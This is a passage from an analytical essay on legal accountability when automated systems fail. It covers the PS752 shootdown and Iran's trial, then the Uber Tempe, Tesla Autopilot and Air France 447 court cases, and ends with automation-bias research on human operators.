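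The radar measures an object's position relative to the vehicle, so the system must know which way the vehicle faces to show a compass direction. Iran's accident investigators wrote in their *Factual Report* of July 2020 that the crew had moved the unit and then failed to follow the procedure for aligning it with north. This turned every direction on the screen by 107 degrees, a figure the investigators later revised to 105. The airliner was flying north-west, on a heading of 309 degrees. Adding 107 gives 416 degrees, which is 56 on the compass, the heading that World of Aviation reports for the aircraft on the crew's display. As it climbed away from the airport, south-east of the unit, the airliner therefore seemed to be coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

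Iran says the unit moved only 100 metres. The Canadian team found that odd, because a Tor would normally drive such a short distance under its own power and keep its alignment. It would be more likely to lose its alignment if it were moved on a trailer with the power off. The team still thought the reported misalignment was likely, whatever the cause.

### Forty-three seconds

| Local time | Event |
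|---|---|
| 04:54 | The unit moves 100 metres, according to Iran |
| 06:07 | The crew switches it from standby to operation, according to Iran |
| 06:12 | PS752 takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The operator begins to assess the aircraft and classes it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to report it, but the message does not reach the coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the aircraft |
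| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, told the press that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. According to Iran's own timeline, the operator had 43 seconds before the first launch, including 20 after his message failed, so Hajizadeh may have meant only the last moments. The operator had another 30 seconds before he fired again.

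The operator fired without waiting for an answer from the coordination centre, and the rules gave him no discretion to do so. World of Aviation quotes the Iranian investigators as saying that operators who cannot reach the centre and receive no command to fire "are not authorised to fire".

Waiting might also have revealed the mistake. The military had cleared the flight to start its engines less than 20 minutes earlier, and Janes (2020) points out that the centre might have noticed the alignment error if the operator's message had arrived. He could not easily tell from his own screen that north was in the wrong place, but the centre had information from outside the vehicle, which the error did not affect.

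The misalignment changed the target's apparent direction but not its altitude or speed, so a climbing airliner should still have looked different to the operator from an incoming cruise missile, at least if the display showed height precisely enough. The Tor can also carry a camera, which might have picked up the aircraft's flashing lights in the dark. IFF may not have helped, because Russian sets can send their queries on a different frequency band from the one airliners use. The Canadian team could not establish which of these aids the vehicle had or whether the operator tried them.

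### Iran's report and Canada's

In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board described a chain of human errors in which the crew misaligned the launcher, a message did not get through, and the operator misidentified the aircraft and fired without approval. The board called the errors in identifying the threat "unanticipated" and left the rest of the military's conduct for the armed forces to investigate. The board belonged to the civil aviation authority, which had a stake in how people judged the decision to keep the airport open.

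The Government of Canada's team accepted much of that chain of events. It found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval, and no evidence that anyone had planned to shoot down an airliner. But it thought the operator would never have targeted the flight without earlier failures by people above him. Senior officials had put missile units beside a working airport on the highest alert, kept the airspace over Tehran open and warned no airline. The military had rated the risk of misidentifying a departing airliner as "low". After the disaster it repeated the assessment, taking the operator's errors into account, and still concluded that the flight had been safe to operate.

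The only safeguard for flights leaving Tehran was that the military had to approve each one before departure. PS752 had that approval. Iran has not shown whether anyone passed the flight's details on to the missile unit or to the officers directly above it.

The case against those officers depends partly on whether the Tor's radar was on. The Canadian team thought it had probably been working for about six hours. Four flights left the airport between the reported move at 04:54 and the departure of PS752. On a misaligned radar, each should have seemed to come from Iraq. An operator who followed the rules would have called the coordination centre, and the officers there should then have noticed the error. Iran says the unit stayed on standby until 06:07. The last of the four flights left at 05:39, so by Iran's account the officers had none of those chances, and PS752 was the first airliner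 to take off after the crew switched the unit to operation. The team doubted that a crew on the highest alert would have left its unit on standby for more than an hour. That is persuasive, but the unit's recorders could settle the matter, and Iran has not given the Canadians access to them.

Canada was not a neutral investigator, because it had lost 55 citizens and was already pursuing a claim against Iran when its team reported. The team also had no access to the witnesses. But its main criticisms of the senior officials rest on facts that can be established without secret intelligence: the airport was open, missile units were near it, and Iran gave airlines no official warning before PS752 left.

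Iran has published nothing substantial about the operator's training. The Canadian team had unconfirmed information that he may have been a trainer on the Tor. If so, he almost certainly knew the alignment procedure and the rule on firing, which makes his fault more serious. His being a trainer would also suggest that more of the same training would not have helped much.

Hajizadeh blamed the failed message on jamming or an overloaded network. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely, although it could not confirm that the operator had tried to call. A force that relies on crews to ask for permission needs a link that works when many of them call at once. Iran has not described any backup.

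### The sentences

Iran first announced charges against six people and later indicted ten. A military court in Tehran sentenced all ten on 16 April 2023, after 20 hearings. According to Bloomberg News' *Iran Sentences 10 Airmen to Prison Over Downed Ukraine Airliner*, the judiciary named none of them and described the main defendant as the commander of the Tor. The accident investigators had referred to an "operator", and a Tor crew can include both a commander and an operator. But the court found that the commander had fired the missiles, so he was presumably the operator the investigators meant.

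Espreso TV's *Iran sentences 10 servicemen in UIA plane downing case* reports that he was sentenced to three years for the deaths and another ten, the maximum, in connection with a breach of orders. Times of Oman's *Iran jails 10 troops for downing Ukrainian airliner* (2023) quotes the judiciary's finding that he fired "contrary to orders" and its explanation that the consequences justified the maximum. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that only ten of the 13 years are enforceable. Those appear to be the ten years for disobedience, in which case the conviction for killing 176 people would have added nothing to his time in prison. The court also ordered him to compensate relatives who had asked for it.

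The other nine received between one and three years. A Tor has a crew of at most four, so at least six of the ten probably worked outside the vehicle. The court therefore seems to have convicted people outside the crew, but no one far up the chain of command. Iran International's *Iran Sentences 10 Low Ranking Personnel Over Downing Of Ukrainian Airliner* (2023) describes all ten as low-ranking.

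The judiciary attributed the commander's action to "ignorance of the situation" and a mistaken belief that the target was hostile, according to *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison In 2020 Downing Of Ukrainian Airliner*. It did not suggest that he knew he was firing at an airliner.

### Why the breach of orders mattered

That belief would have defeated a war-crimes charge under the certainty test that German prosecutors applied to Kunduz. Involuntary manslaughter is easier to prove, but a court still has to decide what a careful operator would have noticed in 43 seconds, on a misaligned display, while expecting an attack.

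A charge of disobedience avoids most of those questions. The prosecution has to show that the rule existed, that the commander knew it and that he fired without receiving a command. The coordination centre's recordings could provide strong evidence of the last point. The commander broke an order that would have stopped him from acting on his misidentification. The captain who shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also misidentified aircraft, but the captain had authority to fire and the crew had followed its procedures.

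There is good reason to punish firing without permission separately. The Guards kept the authority to fire at a higher level, presumably because the people there could see more of the civil traffic. In doing so, they accepted the risk that, if a real cruise missile was coming, a crew waiting for the link to recover might lose whatever it was protecting. A commander who fires without permission replaces their judgment with his own, and he is at fault for that even if he read his display as well as anyone could.

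But his superiors had made the order harder to obey. Hajizadeh said the air-defence network had warned units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night, and that "fingers were hovering over buttons to fire". No American attack came. A crew that hears repeated false warnings and then loses contact may start to treat the lack of a reply as permission to fire. This does not excuse the breach, but a fair inquiry would also ask who issued the warnings and whether crews had ever trained for a loss of contact.

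The length of the sentence is harder to justify. The court based the maximum sentence on the consequences, so a commander who broke the same rule but destroyed a real cruise missile would probably have gone unpunished. Yet if the offence is firing without permission, both commanders are equally guilty.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system would need a different order, because an operator who loses contact with headquarters and does nothing has not broken a rule about obtaining permission. The force would have to order operators to take the system out of automatic mode whenever they lose contact. A court could then check the log for whether the operator did so, which is much simpler than deciding how he should have read the screen.

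### The families' objection

The victims' families rejected the trial as a sham because it lacked independence and held no senior officials accountable, according to the *Chronology of Justice* published by their association, PS752 Justice. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom also called the proceedings "sham trials", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Canada-led Group Denounces ‘Sham Trials’ of Iranian Troops in Ukraine Jet Downing*. Human Rights Watch says the authorities gave families no details of the judicial investigation and harassed some of them. In 2022 the association asked the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court to examine individual responsibility, but the prosecutor has not announced an investigation.

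The families' objection holds even if the commander deserved his sentence. The officials who kept the airport open had hours to decide, and they could have protected departing flights by halting them. No published verdict deals with that decision. The concern that operators are blamed for a system's faults is strong here because the state controlled the evidence, the investigation and the court.

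The emphasis on disobedience also serves Iran's interests abroad. Iran still stresses in its *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025) that its forces fired "without obtaining authorisation, contrary to mandatory military regulations". That may help convict a commander, but it should not release the state from responsibility, because a state answers for what its armed forces do even when they disobey.

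### Claims against Iran and the airline

Some relatives have won judgments in Canada. In May 2021 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice ruled that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism, and in January 2022 it ordered Iran to pay the relatives C$107 million plus interest and costs, according to PS752 Justice. Under Canadian law, the finding of terrorism removes the immunity that Iran could otherwise plead. But Iran took no part in the case, so nobody challenged the plaintiffs' evidence. A month after the first ruling, the Government of Canada's team concluded that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target.

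The same Ontario court ruled against Ukraine International Airlines in June 2024. Under the treaty on airlines' liability, a carrier can limit what it pays if it proves that it was not negligent, and the judge held that the airline had not proved this about its decision to let the flight leave. The Canadian team thought the airline and its pilots very likely knew little of the military activity around Tehran. That finding is compatible with the ruling, because an airline can know little and still fail to show that it tried hard enough to find out.

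Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom are also pursuing Iran through two international bodies. On 4 July 2023 they began a case at the International Court of Justice under the 1971 Montreal Convention, a treaty on crimes against civil aviation (International Court of Justice, 2025). They allege that Iran failed to prevent and punish such crimes and to investigate and prosecute fairly, so the trial of the ten is part of the dispute. The convention's offences require intent, so Iran's account of human error could become an important defence. Iran challenged the court's jurisdiction and the admissibility of the case on 16 January 2025, according to the court's *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2025). That suspended the proceedings on the merits. The four states answered in May 2025, and PS752 Justice lists no ruling since.

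The other claim is before the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The four states rely on Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which prohibits the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This claim may be the simpler one because the states do not have to prove that anyone committed a crime, but Iran denies a breach. ICAO's Council rejected Iran's preliminary objections on 17 March 2025 by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions.

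Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice a month later. It argues that the four states never negotiated in good faith, because they wanted it to admit a breach first. Brazil's representative had dissented on the Council, saying that demanding an admission of responsibility first did not seem compatible with genuine negotiation. Iran also argues that the United Kingdom has not proved that any of its nationals were on board, and complains that the Council held one vote on two separate objections. The four states filed their written answer on 27 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026). The ICAO case is on hold until the court decides the appeal.

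The families' campaign has helped change the rules on accident investigations. PS752 Justice reports that ICAO's Council has adopted an amendment that addresses investigators' conflicts of interest and strengthens their independence. The amendment takes effect on 23 November 2028.

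## Courts on drivers and pilots who watch machines

Iran's military court punished a missile commander mainly for firing without permission, so it did not have to decide how closely he should have watched his screen. Civilian courts have come closer to deciding that question. An Arizona judge sentenced a woman whose job was to watch a self-driving test car. A Florida jury divided the fault for a fatal crash between a motorist and the company that made his driver-assistance system. A French appeal court convicted an airline and an aircraft manufacturer, partly because of how they had prepared pilots to take over from the autopilot.

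These cases are an imperfect guide to weapons cases. The drivers and pilots did not risk enemy attack if they hesitated. The combat immunity that defeated the Flight 655 families' claims does not apply on a public road, so victims can sue, demand a company's records and have a jury decide who was at fault. A court in a weapons case also has to decide first whether the target was the wrong one, because a weapon is supposed to destroy its target, whereas a car should never hit anyone.

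Pilots resemble air-defence crews more closely than drivers do, because a pilot cannot pull over when the automation fails and has to work out what has happened while flying the aircraft.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Vasquez was not steering, but she could take control at any moment by braking, turning the wheel or pressing a knob, much as the operator of a supervised weapon can stop an attack.

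The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; the car was doing 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | None |
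| 4.2 | Vehicle, at first not moving, then travelling in the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, at first not moving, then travelling in the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | The software held back from braking for one second |
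| 0.2 | Bicycle in the car's path | An alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez took the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. Yet the company's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so, and the test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

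Uber had added the one-second pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The company relied on the operator to step in during that second, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded its alert a fifth of a second before impact and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

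The local television station 12News reported in *Backup driver of self-driving Uber car takes plea deal for fatal crash* that Vasquez had less than a second to react, which is roughly the time she had left after looking up. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time, depending on whether the operator saw Herzberg before or after the car came out of a bend. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view.

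Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and kept looking down for five seconds. A camera inside the car showed that she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Streaming service records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

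*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. That would be unreasonable if the alert had to be the driver's first warning, but her job was to watch the road so that she would not need an alert. An operator who waits for a machine to signal its own mistake is not really supervising it. The same is true at an air-defence console, where the software may never signal the mistake.

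### Uber's training and oversight

Uber had trained Vasquez in a course that lasted at least three weeks and ended with supervised driving on public roads. Trainees learned the system's limitations, passed a written and a driving test, and practised on a closed course where motorised dummies stepped into the road. Uber told them to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. Vasquez had driven the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award a few months earlier. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

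Uber failed to check whether its operators kept working as it had trained them. A camera recorded each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and when they did, it was usually because someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the others. Having found that many with so little checking, it had good reason to suspect that more operators were breaking the ban.

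Uber had also removed other protections. About five months before the crash, it stopped sending a second person in each car so that it could run more cars. The second person had mainly recorded the system's behaviour on a laptop, but could also watch the road and discourage the driver from watching television. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

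The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Uber contributed through weak risk assessment and oversight, and through its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. The board also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing factors.

Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing with two people in each car. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Engineers had changed the radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. These measures were ordinary, which suggests that Uber could have taken most of them before Herzberg died. An armed force could similarly record whether operators check a track before accepting its label, and review those records before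 anything goes wrong.

### One defendant in the criminal case

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a letter of 4 March, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons. Eight months later, the NTSB published its findings about Uber's oversight.

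In the same letter, Polk asked the police for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". That is close to the ordinary test for negligence. Polk may have applied a similar test to the company, by asking what its managers should have noticed in their own camera recordings, but the letter does not show this.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Her conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury, so the conviction did not depend on whether a more attentive operator would have saved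 Herzberg.

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. He said that "it was not a question of if but when" a crash would happen. Both could be right, because the more a company relies on one person's attention, the more serious that person's lapse becomes and the more the company ought to do to prevent it.

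The plea also left open a factual dispute that a trial might have settled. Her lawyers said she had been reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Soon after the crash, she had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data did not show this. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. If the lawyers were right about the messages, she was still looking away from the road, but at something her employer had given her to read.

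No civil court examined Uber's conduct either, because the company settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days of her death. Fortune (2018) noted that by settling, Uber had avoided the risk of a legal precedent on liability for autonomous cars. The settlement paid the family quickly but gave other companies no guidance on what a court would expect of them.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and hit a parked vehicle whose two occupants were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

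McGee settled with the victims' side, while Tesla went to trial in a federal court in Miami. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that on 1 August 2025 the jury found the company 33% to blame, which leaves 67% for McGee.

The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features: geofencing to stop McGee from using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check whether he was paying attention, and better automatic braking to respond to hazards outside the car's lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. The fullest statement of the opposing view is the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business lobby filed with three other trade groups in support of Tesla. It argues that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of that year would have prevented the crash.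 McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety functions. Braking for objects outside the lane might also have made cars stop for hazards that were not there.

The point about the accelerator is serious, because pressing it may override automatic braking, however well the braking works. The point is weaker on geofencing, because if geofencing had kept Autopilot off, McGee would have known he was steering the car himself and might not have reached for the phone.

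The argument about what was standard in 2019 is also incomplete. Florida law judges a design by the knowledge available when the company made the product. After a fatal 2016 crash in Florida that also involved a Tesla on Autopilot, the NTSB had already asked six makers of partly automated cars for better ways to detect when a driver stops paying attention. That recommendation is evidence that the danger was known, though it doesn't establish an industry custom.

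The jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Upholds $243M Verdict against Tesla in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. The compensation totals $42.6 million. This appears to be only Tesla's 33% share of the victims' losses, in which case the jury valued those losses at about $129 million. The punitive damages do not depend on that share, and they make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla has to pay.

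In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. It also argued that Florida law barred punitive damages in this case, or at least capped them at three times the compensation, and that the US Constitution capped them at the amount of the compensation. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce lists the appeal as pending. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial, or failing that to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

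| If the appeals court | Compensation ($ million) | Punitive damages ($ million) | Tesla pays ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds the verdict | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Caps punitive damages at three times the compensation | 42.6 | 127.8 | 170.4 |
| Limits them to the amount of the compensation | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.2 |
| Removes them | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Rules for Tesla on liability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

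Before the trial, Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Three of these five outcomes would cost Tesla more than that.

For autonomous weapons, how the jury divided fault may matter more than how much it awarded. The jury could blame McGee for most of the crash and still hold Tesla responsible for a product that made his inattention more likely or more dangerous. A criminal court can only convict or acquit each defendant, so it has no equally direct way to assign two-thirds of the blame to an operator and one-third to a manufacturer, though such a split is often the most accurate description of what went wrong at a console.

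The plaintiffs' theories also have military equivalents. A designer could prevent a battery from entering automatic mode near a civil airport, or have the system prompt an operator who has not touched the console for some time to respond. But Tesla could not raise a government contractor defence or blame an armed force for poor training. It sells to the public, so it could not assume that McGee had practised anything beyond ordinary driving.

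### Air France Flight 447

Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic in the early hours of 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measure the Airbus A330's speed. According to Particle.news' *Paris Court of Appeal Convicts Air France and Airbus* (2026), French accident investigators found that the speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots then pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift and the aircraft stalled.

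The autopilot does most of the flying on a long flight, so pilots get little practice flying by hand at high altitude. This crew had to take over without warning, at night, when they could not trust their airspeed readings. Hawley had described much the same problem with Patriot.

The companies were accused of failing to prepare pilots for this. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks allegations against companies, describes the alleged failures as poor training and a lack of follow-up to earlier incidents. Air France also knew that the probes were prone to trouble. According to razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster* (2026), it increased inspections but postponed replacing the probes while it waited for recommendations from Airbus. It replaced them throughout its fleet after the crash. Both companies denied the charge of involuntary manslaughter.

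French judges have disagreed for years about the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but prosecutors appealed, and Airbus and Air France stood trial in 2022. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted them. It accepted that they had made some errors of "imprudence" but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

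That test is hard to meet in any case about missing training. A prosecutor can show that a course left something out, but must also persuade the court that a better-trained crew would have acted differently in the few minutes that mattered. Earlier incidents show that the companies knew of the danger, but if crews came through them safely, the defence can argue that the existing training was good enough.

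On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal overturned the acquittal. It held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" and called the accident a "foretold catastrophe", according to the aviation magazine Airways. In the court's view, they could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including iced probes and inadequate pilot training. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum.

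The court's reasoning on foreseeability is persuasive. If a company knows that a fault can suddenly return control to the crew, it should teach the crew what to do next. The word "solely" is harder to accept, because the pilots' own inputs stalled the aircraft. It makes most sense if the judges saw those inputs as a result of poor preparation rather than a separate cause. The standard would then be close to the idea of a "forced" error that Bo applies to autonomous weapons.

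The conviction is not final. Airbus (2026) is appealing to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. It points out that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions and the 2019 decision to dismiss the case. Air France has also said it will appeal.

If the conviction stands, it will be a strong precedent for treating poor preparation as a crime by the organisation and not only as an excuse for the operator. The Army's failure to warn Patriot crews of a known software fault before 2003 looks broadly similar. But France exempts the state from this kind of corporate criminal liability, so the reasoning could apply to a company that trains weapon crews under contract, but not to the French state for the training its own armed forces provide.

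### Elish's moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when people and machines share control of a highly automated system and the whole system fails, the human absorbs the moral and legal responsibility. She takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, writes that the moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". This can happen without a company planning it.

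A case should count as support for the theory only if the operator carries more blame than their control over the accident justifies, and this spares the organisation that built or ran the system blame of its own. If any blame on an operator counted, nothing could disprove the theory.

The Vasquez case fits the second part well, because Uber faced no charge although it had removed the second operator and hardly looked at its own recordings. It fits the first part less well, because Vasquez had the time, training and controls to prevent the crash, and there is strong evidence that she was not watching the road. She deserved some of the blame. Prosecutors also accepted a lesser charge and she avoided prison, so any injustice was mainly that Uber faced so few consequences.

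*Benavides* counts against Elish's theory of the moral crumple zone. The jury gave McGee, the nearest human, most of the fault, but still made a very large award against Tesla. It rejected Tesla's argument that he was the sole cause, which would have made him a moral crumple zone. The appeal could still change that, so the case is weaker evidence against the theory than the size of the award suggests.

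Flight 447 is one of Elish's own case studies, yet the 2026 judgment is nearly the opposite of what she describes. The court put all the responsibility on the companies and none on the pilots. There are two reasons for caution. The pilots had died, so the court had no living operator to convict instead. The fines also amounted to a few minutes of either company's revenue, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, so the judgment hardly changed who bore the cost.

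Elish's theory is therefore better as a warning than as a prediction. The outcome seems to depend heavily on who can bring a case and against whom. American prosecutors charged Vasquez, and in 2022 they charged a driver whose Tesla had run a red light on Autopilot and killed two people in California. NHPR describes the California case as probably the first felony case of its kind. The large award against Tesla came from a civil suit that the victims' side brought.

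People harmed by a weapon in combat usually cannot bring such a suit in the United States. That leaves mostly military discipline and criminal law, which in practice deal with individuals. An operator who fails to notice that a weapon has picked the wrong target is therefore more exposed to the problem Elish describes than a driver who fails to notice a pedestrian, even if their mistakes are much the same.

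## Experiments on training and reliance on automation

An operator who may be held responsible for a weapon's mistake should have had a fair chance of catching it. The law generally assumes that a trained and attentive person could have caught it. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption, mostly on doctors, officer cadets and members of the public. Their results are less discouraging than the accidents, but support only some kinds of training.

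### Attention on a long watch

Psychologists have known since the 1940s, from research prompted by wartime radar watches, that people waiting for rare signals start to miss more of them within about half an hour. This happens even when they are trying to concentrate. The obvious answer is to rotate crews more often, but commanders decide that, not operators.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats while software marked possible targets. The cues didn't improve performance when people were alert. When they were tired, detection with the cues held up, but they became more confident in their false alarms, which were reports of threats that weren't there. A tired operator at a weapon console may therefore be surer of a wrong "hostile" label and less likely to ask anyone else about it.

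### Experts who followed wrong advice

Some of the clearest figures on automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

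| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. They had come to trust the suggestions after ten correct ones, and an air-defence operator may see thousands of correct labels before a wrong one. But rating a mammogram takes fine judgment, whereas an operator can tell whether an aircraft is climbing by reading a number, if the display shows it.

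This effect can occur without time pressure. Fingerprint examiners use software that ranks possible matches. When researchers secretly shuffled the ranking, examiners spent more time on whichever print came first, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. An AI decision-support system that ranks targets could steer an analyst's attention in the same way before the analyst has formed an opinion.

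### Horowitz and Kahn's curve

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

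Participants practised five times with feedback and then judged ten aircraft. Part of each aircraft was hidden, and they had ten or seven seconds to judge it. After they answered, an adviser usually recommended an identification, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

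Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI. Knowledge counted for a fifth of the score and was tested with two quiz questions so hard that only 25 people answered both correctly. Familiarity, which meant having heard or read about AI, counted for two-fifths. Experience counted for the other two-fifths, and meant having done some programming, or having used AI applications and recognised them as AI.

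The table shows how often the researchers' model predicted that people would change their answer after AI advice.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with almost no background in AI were a little wary of it. Those with some background relied on it most, and those with the most background relied on it less. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In the raw data, reliance peaked near the average background score, so the typical adult was close to the point of greatest reliance.

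This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make a novice operator more likely to accept a wrong label. But the study doesn't establish this, because it compared different people at a single point in time and nobody took a course. The differences were also modest, and the decline among the highest scorers is based on relatively few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

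The study also measured general background in AI, which is different from knowing how a particular system fails. A ten-minute lesson on why a descending jet can look like an anti-radiation missile might help operators more than a week on the principles of machine learning. The curve is still a reason for armed forces to test what trainees do when the software is wrong, because trainees who have just learned a little may feel more prepared than they are.

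### The value of being able to do the task unaided

Automation can erode the skills it replaces, because an operator whose software labels every track gets little practice at labelling them. The practice rounds give indirect evidence of how that loss might affect reliance on AI advice. People who got none of the five practice aircraft right later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The best performers also paid more attention to how well the AI had been tested. They changed their answers about 20% of the time for a well-tested AI and 16% for one still being tested, while poor performers treated the two alike.

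These are differences between people, not a decline in the same person over time, but they suggest that operators should keep practising identification with the software's label switched off. An operator who can't do the task alone has little basis for overruling a machine that is said to do it better.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could consult AI and found that the teams best at answering questions were not the best at using the AI. Middling teams best balanced accepting and rejecting its advice, while one strong team rejected too much good advice. An instructor therefore can't assume that a unit's best radar operator will also be its best supervisor.

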